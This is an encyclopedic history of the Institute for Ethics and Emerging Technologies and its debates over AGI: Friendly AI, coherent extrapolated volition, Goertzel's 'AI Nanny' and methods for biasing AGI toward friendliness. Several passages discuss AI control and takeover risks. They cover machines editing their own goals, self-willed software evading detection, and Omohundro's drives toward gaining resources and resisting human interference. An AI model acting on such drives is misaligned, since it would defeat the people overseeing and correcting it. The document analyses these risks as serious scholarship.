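# The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Its Writing on the Future of AI

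## How the institute began and what it stood for (1998–2009)

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) is a small American think tank that studies the ethics and politics of new technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded it in 2004, and Hughes still directs it. It grew out of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. The institute added the political condition that democratic governments must regulate such technology for safety and ensure that everyone can get it.

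Transhumanists were thinking about artificial intelligence well before 2004. Discussion usually starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can, and moves on to superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human minds in almost every field. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear account, in 1965, of how superintelligence might come about. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, a machine that outdid people at all such tasks could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Transhumanists use the term "Singularity" for the predicted point at which self-improving machines change the world faster than people can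 follow.

Bostrom reported that some transhumanists thought the Singularity likely, while others expected that AI would never bring any very sudden change. He thought the movement did not need the prediction, because memory drugs, prosthetics and genetic engineering already existed or were at most a few decades away.

### From the transhumanist association to a think tank

In the early 1990s the extropians, a group around the writer Max More in California, gave transhumanism its first modern definition and a strongly libertarian slant, from which More later distanced himself. Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 as a common organisation for transhumanists of all political views. They also wanted to shed the cultishness that critics saw in the earlier groups. In his *Announcement* (1998), an email to other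 transhumanists, Bostrom gave the aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline".

Hughes came to the movement too late to have co-founded the association, although some accounts name him as a co-founder. In *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, Hughes (2011) recalled that Mike Treder, later the institute's managing director, was among the first people to recruit him to transhumanism, in 2001.

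The WTA admitted people of every political view, so it had trouble acting on any one of them. In a letter to supporters, Hughes described the institute as an attempt at a left-of-centre policy think tank "working in tandem" with the WTA (IEET, 2016). It gathered transhumanists who agreed that governments should exist, be democratic and provide public goods, which left them less to fight about. The founders kept "transhumanism" out of the name so that intellectuals outside the movement could take part without sharing its stigma or quarrels.

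Sources differ on whether the institute began in 2004 or 2005. Bostrom's history gives 2004, and the institute took over the movement's journal in November of that year. Hughes, writing in 2016, said "eleven years ago", which points to 2005. Most likely, the founders incorporated the institute in 2004 and its programmes started the next year. Hughes dates one of them, on neurotechnology and spiritual life, to 2005. The institute was modest, and the contact page of the Journal of Evolution and Technology gives its address as Hughes's office at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut.

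Bostrom chaired the board for six years and stepped down in December 2011, when he became a Senior Fellow. Throughout that time he also ran the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he directed from 2005. Hughes wrote that colleagues had "implored" Bostrom to stay on as chair as long as he did. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the WTA under professional service but does not list the IEET among his positions. A biographical note at Edge, a website for essays by scientists and philosophers, calls the institute "a kind of virtual think tank". The IEET was therefore not an early vehicle for Bostrom's research. Hughes ran it, with Treder as full-time managing director from about the end of 2008, after a promotion at Trinity College left Hughes with less time.

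The institute was separate from the WTA more in politics and purpose than in people. George Dvorsky, a Canadian science writer who later chaired the institute's board, served on the WTA's board from 2004 to 2006, according to IEET's *Journalism, Human Enhancement & The Singularity* (2013).

### The technoprogressive argument

Hughes coined the term "democratic transhumanism" in 2002. *Democratic transhumanism* (Hughes, 2005) applied it to transhumanists with liberal, social-democratic or radical-democratic politics. Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) located this position by adding a third axis, "biopolitics", to the familiar axes of cultural and economic politics. The new axis runs from people who welcome the technological alteration of human beings to "bioconservatives" who oppose it. Hughes and the extropians agreed on culture and biopolitics but disagreed on economics. Hughes wanted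 government to do much more, both to regulate new technologies and to spread their benefits beyond a wealthy or technically skilled few.

The institute called its position technoprogressivism, the view that technology frees people when it is democratically regulated for safety and made available to all. Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism who counted Hughes as a friend, worked out the fullest early version in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005), published on his blog, Amor Mundi. He argued that new technology can cure disease and end poverty, but that it will widen existing inequalities and create new dangers if companies or national interests steer it without democratic control. He therefore did not count technical advance as progress unless its costs, risks and benefits were shared more fairly. He also thought that fairness, education and civil rights, though worth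 having, were not enough to deal with the problems technology now creates unless technical progress supported them.

Carrico called for a basic income for everyone, which would let workers refuse bad terms and offset the concentration of wealth that automation brings. The other two demands were universal public health care, with a grant for people who choose to modify their bodies, and a democratic world federation, which Carrico argued was needed to deal with planetary problems.

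Libertarian transhumanists thought none of this was necessary. At a WTA conference in Chicago, the inventor Ray Kurzweil opposed both taxpayer-funded health care and regulation of new technology, according to a journalist's report that Carrico reproduced on Amor Mundi in October 2007. Kurzweil argued that even outright bans could not stop new technology. "I don't recall when we voted that there would be an internet," he told the audience. Hughes described the wider outlook as a belief that technology will end scarcity with no need for public policy, or through free markets alone.

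Kurzweil's example is a poor one for his case. As Carrico had pointed out two years earlier, American governments subsidised and regulated every medium from the postal service onward, and paid for the creation of the internet. One reader of the 2007 post, a co-founder of the Immortality Institute, which promotes life extension, took a position in between and argued that the internet was bound to come but that its particular rules were negotiable and depended on activists. That is close to what technoprogressives needed, because their argument requires only that voters can affect who controls a technology and who gains from it, not that they can stop it.

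It works best for things that a state can test and distribute, such as a drug or a prosthesis. AI fits less easily, because a machine that can act on its own raises the question of who controls it before the question of who gets access to it. Hughes addressed the question of control separately, in arguments about AI and the singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

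### Five programmes and a network of affiliates

Hughes's letter for the IEET lists the original programmes of work:

- the "Longevity Dividend", the case that slowing ageing would benefit whole societies as well as the people who live longer;
- rights of the person, which covered reproductive and disability rights as well as personhood (the status of a being that holds rights of its own) for beings that are not human;
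- criticism of popular culture, meant to move novelists and film-makers past stories in which technology is simply a menace;
- catastrophic risks, including the part technologies play in causing disasters and in preventing them;
- "Cyborg Buddha", on what neurotechnology might do to moral behaviour and spiritual life.

None of the institute's five programmes was devoted to AI, which fell mainly under catastrophic risks. Hughes recalled that in the 2000s hundreds of organisations were already working on nuclear weapons, biosecurity or asteroids, but they ignored the less probable dangers of future technologies. AI also fell under rights, because a personhood that does not depend on species could extend to a machine mind, an artificial system that has, or is supposed to have, consciousness and a will of its own. The institute also wrote constantly about automation and basic income, though this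 theme never had its own programme.

The institute's agenda was large for an organisation that, by Hughes's account, ran on a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. He later judged that the agenda had suited an organisation with a budget of several million, and in 2016 he proposed narrowing it.

The institute had too little money to employ many scholars, so it affiliated them instead. A fellow usually had a post elsewhere and gave the institute some articles and the use of their name in return for publicity. Hughes admitted that the institute had expected little of the people whose work it promoted. It also had a larger group of affiliate scholars, under a scheme that the IEET (2015) described as a decade old. Although affiliation was the usual arrangement, IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology*, an undated statement of its position, says that grants and donations fund fellows and interns.

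Several people on the IEET's current list of fellows have written about AI. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, works on technology and risk, and the philosopher Susan Schneider works on the mind and AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, specialises in AI safety. Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, and John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, both wrote about machines taking over human jobs. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argued in a book for regulating a future with "virtual persons". Not all of them were fellows in the institute's first years; Danaher was still an affiliate scholar in 2016. Bostrom is no longer on the list.

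Hughes and a few colleagues often stated their position on AI, but the IEET's fellows had their own views. A fellow's article on the institute's website is therefore evidence of what that person believed and what Hughes was willing to publish, not necessarily of a position the whole institute shared.

### The journal

The oldest part of the institute is its journal, which predates the institute itself. Bostrom and Pearce started it in 1998, along with the WTA, and Bostrom was its first editor. It was first called the Journal of Transhumanism and later became the Journal of Evolution and Technology. The journal covered AI from its first issue in March 1998, which included a paper by the roboticist Hans Moravec on when computer hardware would match the human brain. In June, the economist Robin Hanson followed with a paper on whether a singularity was "just around the corner" and what explosive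 economic growth would take.

The Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History* wrongly dates the journal's first renaming to November 2004, when the institute took over from the WTA (the journal has since changed its name again). Walker (2001), in *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, had announced the new title more than three years earlier, on 19 July 2001. Mark Walker, a Toronto philosopher who was then the editor, gave his reasons four days later in *Re: Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2001). He had presented transhumanist papers at a congress of Canadian philosophers while avoiding the word, and when he used it in private conversation afterwards, it was "a real conversation stopper". The replacement title was one of Bostrom's suggestions. When the founders left "transhumanism" out of the institute's name in 2004, they were repeating a step the journal had already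 taken for much the same reason.

The correction also applies to the journal's best-known paper, Bostrom's "Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios," which appeared in volume 9 in 2002. The WTA published the journal at the time. The institute did not yet exist, and it later inherited the paper with the back issues. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the idea became central to later work on the dangers of AI.

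The journal continued to publish work that, in its editors' words, mainstream journals "shun as too speculative, radical, or interdisciplinary", though it has accepted only about a fifth of submissions. Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and lawyer, became its editor in January 2008.

### Carrico's case against the movement

Carrico set out the technoprogressive argument in 2005, but two years later he was attacking the movement that the institute belonged to. He had ties to that movement through Hughes, whom he called a colleague and a friend, and the two had defended basic income together on a conference panel in 2005. Carrico is not on the institute's current list of fellows, but the list omits former fellows, including Bostrom, so his absence doesn't rule out an earlier post.

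In the 2007 post on Amor Mundi, he complained that organised transhumanism favours technocratic elites over democratic deliberation, whatever its individual members believe. He argued that transhumanists see progress as an accumulation of technical capacities that happens by itself, and that some expect it to end the old conflicts over who gets what. On this view, public argument about costs and risks is a distraction, and decisions can be left to those who understand the technology or pay for it. He drew on the Chicago conference to support his argument. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had told the journalist that ordinary citizens "wouldn't know what to do with eternal life" and that scientists should not bear ethical responsibility for their inventions.

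Carrico thought the movement's democrats made this worse by lending respectability to people whose politics they opposed. He worried about the movement even though it had fewer than 5,000 members. In an excerpt in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he argued that transhumanist ways of talking had a "disproportionate and deranging influence" on how the public debates technology.

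The co-founder of the Immortality Institute objected that Minsky was not typical. He added that the political uses of a prediction don't affect whether it is true, and that an atomic bomb explodes no matter who stands to profit from the idea of it. The second point is right, but it doesn't answer Carrico's four listed complaints, which are about how transhumanists think decisions about technology should be made and would stand even if every forecast came true.

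In a defence that Carrico quoted at length on Amor Mundi in February 2009, Hughes argued that transhumanism continues the Enlightenment and inherited a political disagreement from it. French thinkers drew egalitarian conclusions and wanted a strong democratic state, while British and American thinkers leaned toward market freedom. Hughes argued that the modern movement includes both traditions, so democratic transhumanism is as authentic as libertarian transhumanism. In his view, automation can free people from labour, "but we need collective action to get there". He also thought his side was gaining, because as transhumanists began to take catastrophic risks seriously they had to think about regulation and security, which weakened the anti-government right among them. He treated the "Singularitarian subculture" separately, because he considered it millennialist.

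Carrico replied that Hughes had the proportions backwards. He said that hardly any transhumanists cared about basic income and that more of them would attack it as socialism, while an overwhelming majority believed in some version of the Singularity. In his view, Hughes was counting something incidental as part of the movement and disowning something close to its core. A survey of transhumanists could have helped settle this, but Carrico offered only his impression. He also argued that there is no such thing as "technology in general", because politics decides which techniques people develop and for whom, and that a movement that includes both socialists and anarcho-capitalists has no common technology policy to offer.

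That second argument applies more to the WTA than to the institute, which Hughes and Bostrom had set up to exclude people who saw no need for government. The charge of lending respectability is harder to dismiss, because so many people served both bodies. Carrico had also asked where the money would come from. In 2007 he pointed to a $4 million gift to the transhumanist cause from Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, and predicted that wealthy backers would come to steer the movement while its democrats gave them cover. By 2016 Hughes was writing that Thiel's philanthropy had "dominated futurist organizations" and that Thiel had backed Donald Trump. Hughes concluded that libertarian transhumanism needed a visible technoprogressive opponent.

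## Democratic control and rights for machine minds (2004–2013)

In September 2007 Hughes spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He assumed that most of the audience believed in AGI, as he did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence were working on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence designed so that its goals stay good for humanity. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) called this a good project but explained why he did not trust it to work and what he wanted governments to do.

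### Why Hughes doubted Friendly AI

Hughes began with the belief, shared by most of the room, that AGI is likely and dangerous. He thought machine minds would very likely surpass human ones within fifty years, though he admitted he had believed this since he was about twelve, for "not entirely rational reasons". He later found a justification in sociology. Organisations have memories and intentions and reproduce themselves, so he counted them as crude intelligences above the human level. He suspected that AI might emerge similarly from computer networks, without any single laboratory designing it. It could then magnify the malice or stupidity of the people who controlled it, or develop a will opposed to theirs.

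He also expected an AI to be deeply alien. His family had kept a gecko for ten years, and he had never felt any communication with it, although he estimated that they shared 60% of their DNA. An AI would have no common ancestry with people. It might think so fast that people looked like statues to it, and it might try to talk to the New York Stock Exchange or the bacteria in our gut before it noticed us.

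Hughes did not think an ethical code would close that gap. He argued that a perfectly utilitarian computer would push a man off a bridge to stop a train that was about to kill five children, and he would not want to stand next to it. He also expected a machine's motivations to drift, or the machine to edit them. He gave the example of a robot that swears on Wikipedia's entry for "honor" not to kill anyone, and then goes to change the entry.

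Yudkowsky had considered both problems three years earlier. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he rejected every scheme for giving an AI a short list of moral principles, so Hughes's objection to ethical codes does not apply to his proposal. He listed preserving goals in a self-modifying system as a basic requirement of Friendly AI, and called it "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". Hughes's robot edits the entry because honour was never one of its goals. A machine that maximises a fixed goal will not let anyone tamper with that goal, because tampering would make the goal harder to achieve.

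This answer works only for a machine with a fixed goal. Yudkowsky himself warned that a method such as directed evolution could produce a self-modifying system that maintains no such goal, and he considered that an easy way to wipe out humanity. Hughes was worried about software that evolves on the internet. Hughes's point about drift holds for that kind of AI, but it argues more against building AI that way than against Friendly AI.

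### The charge of millennialism

Hughes also criticized the Singularitarians themselves. When he pressed them, they agreed that AI might end in catastrophe, yet they still wanted to develop it at full speed, trusting that a Friendly AI would arrive like Christ with a host of angels. He called this a millennialist bias and said he had utopian and apocalyptic moods of his own. He said that a person who fears nuclear war and works for arms control is dealing with a real risk, whereas expecting "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab to solve the world's problems is magical thinking.

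Hughes had made the charge more harshly in an earlier paper, "The Politics of Transhumanism", which described the Singularity as a "techno-Rapture" for alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, replied that the source Hughes cited for this offered no evidence, and that critics have to answer the technical arguments before they attribute a belief to religious fervour. His example was the aeroplane, which flew even though people had told stories about winged angels long before the Wright brothers. Hughes had also written that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action. Yudkowsky asked in response, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He added that Singularity advocates were a separate group from the extropians and included progressives such as Ben Goertzel,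 the AI researcher who later proposed an "AI Nanny".

Yudkowsky was right about the order of argument, and the 2007 version of the charge is better because it identifies an error in reasoning, but it still fits him badly. He did not expect AI to turn out well by default. In 2004 he wrote that the Earth was "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces", meaning that a careless designer might train an AI to make people smile and get a solar system full of molecular smiles. The remark about three men in a lab describes him more accurately. He later wrote that it was "vastly easier to obtain a hundred million dollars of funding" than to achieve global political change, and he planned accordingly.

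### Detection and enhancement

Hughes proposed five measures of his own. Designers should give AI the ability to recognise human feelings and perhaps to empathise with them. Governments and security firms should watch for self-willed software, people should enhance their own minds, and everyone should share in the income from automation. Societies should also decide which minds have which rights and duties. The appeal to empathy does not fit well with the gecko example, and Hughes conceded that machine minds would probably evolve beyond human emotions anyway.

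That summer the Storm Worm, a network of hijacked computers, had spread to as many as two million machines. When researchers tried to examine it, it flooded their connections with traffic, which one security expert called a new behaviour. Hughes argued that software need only be as clever as a cockroach to do a lot of harm, though he did not claim that the worm was intelligent. He also said that almost nobody in computer security was thinking about what might come next. To improve detection, he wanted to extend the existing networks for tracking viruses. He cited as a legal precedent the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some forty countries restrict exports of weapons and of certain software and supercomputers.

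A force that polices AI would probably need AI of its own, and Hughes recognised that the stronger this AI was, the less sure the force could be of controlling it. He compared the problem to a soldier taking an elephant into battle. He had no solution, and acknowledged that people might be unable to build strong enough defences.

That was one reason Hughes wanted people to enhance themselves. We already know roughly how human beings think, and some of them are friendly, so he thought that cleverer humans might stay ahead of machines and keep a part in controlling them. Singularitarians answered that an AI would improve itself too quickly for humans to keep up. Hughes replied that, if so, people should discuss how to prevent that. Enhancement also raises a problem of control, and he insisted that people with vast powers must be accountable too.

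### Automation and a social wage

The economic measure was a "social wage", an income that everyone would draw from the productivity of machines. To show its urgency, Hughes said that Marshall Brain expected 50% unemployment by 2050 and that the National Academy of Sciences had just published a paper with a forecast of 60% by 2030.

Neither quite matches the forecast in Brain's *Robotic Nation*, which predicts that more than half of American workers will be unemployed in 2055. Brain reached that date by extrapolating the growth of computing power and imagining humanoid robots on sale for about $10,000 in 2030. He also thought pilots would probably be the first large group to lose their jobs, perhaps as early as 2015, but airlines still employ pilots.

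The 60% figure comes from a pilot study that the economist Stuart Elliott presented at a workshop in 2007, as described in the National Academies' *Promising New Data and Research Methods*. Elliott took 52 human abilities from a government database of occupations and set aside 30 at which he believed computers were already better. He grouped the rest into language, reasoning, vision and movement, each on a seven-point scale. He then read recent AI research and assumed that its ideas would take a decade to develop and another decade to spread. On that basis, he estimated that computers in 2030 would score 4 for language, 5 for reasoning, and 3 each for vision and movement. He compared these scores with what each occupation demands and concluded that computers would be able to substitute for people in occupations that employed 60% of the workforce, including 90% of office support jobs but only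 6% of legal ones.

Elliott was forecasting what computers could do, and he told his audience that "you are not supposed to believe any of this" because it was only a trial of the method. *Job Skills of the Future in Researchers' Crystal Ball* (Cech, 2007) reported Elliott's explanation that 60% of workers would not necessarily be unemployed by 2030. Hughes called the figure "probably way too optimistic" but still presented it as a forecast of unemployment.

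The sociologist Kenneth Spenner, who commented on the study at the workshop, explained that the two differ because technology affects jobs in Elliott's model only by destroying them. Applied thirty years earlier, the model would have correctly predicted that digital switching would eliminate telephone operators, but it would have missed the call centres and telemarketing firms that the same switches made possible.

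Events so far have supported Spenner's view. Writing a letter of recommendation is a level 4 language task on Elliott's scale, and chatbots were doing it years before 2030, but US unemployment was still only 4.0% in November 2026. Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell partly because people stopped looking for work, and that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Even if all of them counted as unemployed, the rate would rise by less than one percentage point. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but manufacturing grew, helped by investment in AI. A machine's ability to do a job has turned out to be a poor guide to when workers lose it, though mass unemployment could still come in the roughly three years left before 2030.

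The case for a social wage does not depend on either date. According to a summary by SSTI, an American group that promotes technology-based economic development, Elliott himself speculated that society might one day have to provide income outside paid work. The institute's journal published a special issue on the question in February 2014, titled *Technological Unemployment and the Basic Income Guarantee*.

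Hughes's *Are Technological Unemployment and a Basic Income Guarantee Inevitable or Desirable?* (2014) introduced a journal issue and summarised his own paper in it. He argued that retraining, subsidies and job protection would only delay the loss of work. If machines did a job better and more cheaply, and their advantage doubled every two years, voters would eventually stop paying to protect the human worker, and some kind of basic income would be inevitable. He expected left and right to unite behind it for a while, then split over the heavy taxation a decent income would need.

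Not all the contributors agreed with him. Gary Marchant, Yvonne Stevens and James Hennessy thought a basic income would have a "corrosive effect on the social fabric" and leave people without a purpose. Katarzyna Gajewska pointed out that if wages disappear, the state loses the taxes on them just when it needs more revenue. Walker proposed a value-added tax, which does not fall on wages directly, while Riccardo Campa wanted the state to own banks and industry. In 2007 Hughes had named sex work as one of the few jobs that might survive advanced robots, and in the special issue John Danaher examined whether it would.

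### The essay against benevolent rule

In January 2010, Hughes returned to the question of control in *Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010). He argued that the Enlightenment had left transhumanists two ideas of government: liberal democracy, which trusts people to know their own interests, and enlightened despotism, in which a wise ruler pursues those interests for them. Frederick II of Prussia promoted religious tolerance and Joseph II of Austria abolished serfdom, both without asking the masses. Hughes thought some transhumanists now wanted to give the ruler's role to a machine.

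Hughes cited the WTA's 2005 and 2007 surveys of its members as evidence that democracy had a weak hold on the movement. A third of respondents did not say yes when asked whether multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best of the existing political orders. This is weak evidence of support for despotism. Max More, for example, wanted to move beyond democracy towards a minimal state, and Hughes acknowledged that libertarians like More had never supported enlightened despots.

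Hughes then turned to Bostrom's singleton, which he at one point called a "global dictator". The phrase is unfair, because *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) requires only that the top agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A democratic world republic would qualify, and elected representatives could set its goals. The world federation that Carrico had demanded on behalf of technoprogressives might also qualify if it were strong enough. Bostrom found the concept useful because a singleton could stop arms races and other contests that no single state can end.

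Hughes quoted the democratic option himself, but Bostrom's own list of dangers would have served Hughes's argument better. If one state goes bad, its people can emigrate and its neighbours can overtake it, but a bad singleton has no neighbours, and surveillance and mind control might let it last for ever. Starting with a democratic constitution does not remove that risk.

The essay mainly criticized coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky explained the idea with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not get him what he wants. Under CEV, a superintelligence would make this kind of correction for all humanity, on much harder questions, and would act where people's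 corrected wishes agreed.

Hughes saw this as a repeat of the Marxist-Leninist theory of false consciousness, with a computer in place of the Party. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark that it would be silly, even dangerous, to argue with your own extrapolated volition, but left out the next paragraph, where Yudkowsky wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to agree with it. Yudkowsky added that he needed to make his own decisions "so that someday I can grow up and vote". He imagined the CEV as emergency first aid for civilisation, to be followed by direct voting once people were wise enough. Hughes's claim that Yudkowsky wanted humanity to give up governing itself is therefore too strong.

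Other parts of the proposal support Hughes. Nobody outside the project votes on whether to start the AI. The programmers may halt it beforehand, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but they may not steer it after that. Yudkowsky also refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong, and he admitted that an extrapolated majority might disenfranchise a fifth of humanity. The AI is supposed to change course, or shut itself down, if people's extrapolated wishes require it, but this safeguard works only if the AI works out those wishes correctly. If it doesn't, people cannot vote to correct it, and in this respect the comparison with despotism holds.

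Yudkowsky accepted much the same objection when the ruler was human. He wrote that no politician should claim to follow a person's true wishes while that person protests. But he thought machines needed different precautions, and Michael Anissimov, another defender of CEV, had given a reason in 2007 that Hughes quoted at length. Anissimov argued that power corrupts people because evolution rewarded those who used it to help allies and punish enemies. He said engineers could build an AI with no selfish motives, which could be immune to this corruption.

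That may well be true of corruption, but it doesn't address mistakes. Elections also remove rulers who are honest but wrong, and the AI that fills the solar system with smiley faces makes a mistake without being corrupt.

Blackford, who edited the institute's journal, recommended the essay a year later in a blog post, *James Hughes* (Blackford, 2011), as important but "a bit inconclusive". The essay does end weakly. Hughes listed recent failures of democracy, from American health care to climate talks, and admitted that he too would be tempted by an enlightened machine if he could believe in one. His positive argument came from *Citizen Cyborg*, where he had claimed that enhancement, assistive AI and better communications would help ordinary citizens understand and pursue their own interests, and so strengthen democracy. A reader of Blackford's blog raised the more practical worry that crises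 would probably arrive before any friendly AI did, so the usual power-seekers would run the world order that emerged to deal with them.

### Personhood for machines

Hughes wanted democracy to include machines. In the 2007 talk he said that robot minds deserve the same treatment as human minds, in keeping with the institute's view that rights belong to persons of any species or material. In his view, a machine that could understand and obey the obligations of a democratic society should be able to own property and vote.

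This tests what a mind can do and doesn't settle whether it is conscious. Hughes distinguished "self-willed" machines from "zombie" ones, which do the work without being conscious, but he gave no way to tell them apart. A zombie that always obeyed the law might pass. Copying is another difficulty, because a program that qualified for one vote could make a million copies of itself before election day. In a 2026 essay, Hughes was still working on how to admit machine minds.

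He worried more about what designers might do to such a mind before it could claim any rights. He asked whether forcing it always to put human interests first is how we want to treat other sentient beings. He compared this to compulsory re-education for racists, which might improve them but would still violate their freedom of thought. He recommended Bostrom's principles for creating artificial minds ethically, which require a commitment to letting the mind flourish. He thought a designer should not cap a mind's IQ at 120, but that whether it should be free to reach 120 million was a separate question.

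Hughes's answer to that was licensing. Drivers need a licence because cars are dangerous, and he argued that a mind seeking comparably dangerous abilities should need one too. He thought abilities as destructive as bombs should stay with accountable governments, and he was willing to discuss banning some technologies altogether. Licensing would let a machine be a citizen without being all-powerful. It fits less well with his plan for security forces to detect and hunt down self-willed machine intelligence, because a self-willed machine is also the most likely candidate for rights. Hughes did not say who would decide how to treat such a machine, or whether it would get a hearing first.

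In practice, the institute campaigned first for animals. In December 2013, it and other organisations held a conference at Yale University on extending personhood to other species. Wesley J. Smith, a conservative American lawyer, objected to the campaign, arguing that human beings are exceptional and that raising the status of animals may lower that of humans. The same objection would apply to machines, with more force in one respect, because they could be made much faster and in larger numbers than animals can be bred and raised.

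## Disputes over how to make advanced AI safe (2011–2015)

In September 2011, twenty months after Hughes's essay against rule by a benevolent machine, the institute republished a proposal for something similar. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) suggested building an AGI somewhat smarter than people and letting it keep order for up to two centuries, giving humanity time to work out what kind of Singularity it wanted and how to bring it about safely. Goertzel, a fellow of the institute who was building AGI himself, admitted that the idea irritated him. He compared the nanny to government, which he also found offensive but thought necessary.

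### The AI Nanny

The nanny would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, which Goertzel considered only mildly superhuman. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world and command a large force of robots, along with robot factories and self-driving cars. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve its built-in goals, which would include:

- a strong inhibition against changing those goals;
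- a strong inhibition against changing its own intelligence quickly;
- a duty to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods;
- a duty to prevent technologies that would stop it doing its job;
- a strong inhibition against anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand;
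- a duty to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

Goertzel based his case on five premises. The first three were that nobody can halt technical progress, that destruction keeps getting cheaper and easier, and that people are losing the ability to monitor these developments. The fourth was that a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity. He thought a determined effort might produce a nanny in a couple of decades, whereas Friendly AI needed "astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science". The fifth premise, a value judgement, was that a permanent brake on technology would be undesirable, so the nanny had to be temporary.

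Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute disputed that comparison in 2012, objecting that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI first. Goertzel's design does avoid one of them, because a machine that barely modifies itself does not have to preserve its goals through repeated redesigns. But somebody still has to give it the right goals. To obey the rule about majorities, for example, it must predict what billions of people would think of a plan they have never heard of, which is a smaller version of the task in CEV. A mistake would also be very hard to reverse once the machine controlled the robots. Goertzel called the specification of goals a "tough problem, without a perfect solution", and conceded that the nanny might misread even its duty to listen. The objection mostly succeeds, because although a nanny may be easier to build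 than a friendly superintelligence, giving it the wrong goals could still be fatal.

Goertzel's answer on the machine's motives was weaker. Like Anissimov, he saw no reason why power should corrupt a machine. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AIs would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Goertzel described this argument as mainly evolutionary and said it applied only to an AI competing with rivals of similar power. But Omohundro had traced these drives to the nature of goal-driven systems. The nanny is goal-driven by design, so even without a rival it could discover that extra resources helped it and human interference hindered it.

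Goertzel accepted that putting the AI nanny in charge would require either one party to install it without asking anyone else or the great powers to cooperate far more than they did. He hoped that growing danger would make cooperation easier. The nanny's builders might add a secret password, but he suggested that the fear of rivals torturing them for it would deter them, and that open, democratic development would reduce the risk. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after the machine started. One reader on the institute's site doubted that the plan would get that far, because several groups would probably reach human-level AI at about the same time and the nanny might not be the strongest system.

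Goertzel (2012) took the idea to an academic journal in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity came in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people or human-level AIs had chosen not to pursue it. Goertzel offered the nanny as one way this could happen. He now also considered a nanny that would permanently prevent the Singularity, an outcome he had treated as undesirable in his fifth premise.

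### Better odds without a guarantee

In February 2012, the institute's own journal published a less drastic approach. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt (2012) argued that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of minds far more intelligent than ours. A mathematical proof would need major advances in several fields and a formal definition of friendliness, which moral philosophers have never produced. It might also need a formal description of the physical world. Goertzel and Pitt aimed instead to make AGI "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly, and they took their examples from OpenCog, an open-source AGI project they were working on.

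Several of Goertzel and Pitt's nine methods concern how to design and raise an AGI. It should learn ethics through reasoning, imitation, empathy and past cases. Its teachers should match the lessons to its development, since an AGI that has not yet learned to share with its peers, for example, will get little from a lecture on the abstract nature of justice. They also wanted an AGI to have stable top-level goals, because people often drop or contradict their goals and many abuse power when they get it. Early self-improvement should be slow, with people closely involved. They noted that this was almost the opposite of "AI boxing", the proposal to confine an AGI and restrict its contact with the world.

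Goertzel and Pitt also wanted people to settle the AGI's values together, whereas CEV would leave this to software. People with opposed views would explore detailed scenarios with one another, as negotiators had done in South Africa at the end of apartheid. They called the result they hoped for a "coherent blended volition", in which everyone could recognise enough of their own view. Their approach answers part of Hughes's complaint about CEV, because people do the deliberating. But it is hard to do for all of humanity, and they admitted that the internet mostly brought together people who already agreed.

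Another proposal was a community of AGIs with similar ethics that could correct any member that went wrong. Its proponents acknowledged that one AGI might improve itself so fast that the others could no longer stop it.

The most surprising recommendation was to build advanced AGI "sooner not later". Goertzel and Pitt reasoned that the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on later ones, so starting early would give ethical theory more time to keep up. This holds only if early success does not attract money and competitors, which would speed up progress again. They acknowledged that this argument was also their reason for working on OpenCog. They could not estimate how much any of the nine methods would help, so they had no evidence that the methods would achieve their aim of "more likely than not".

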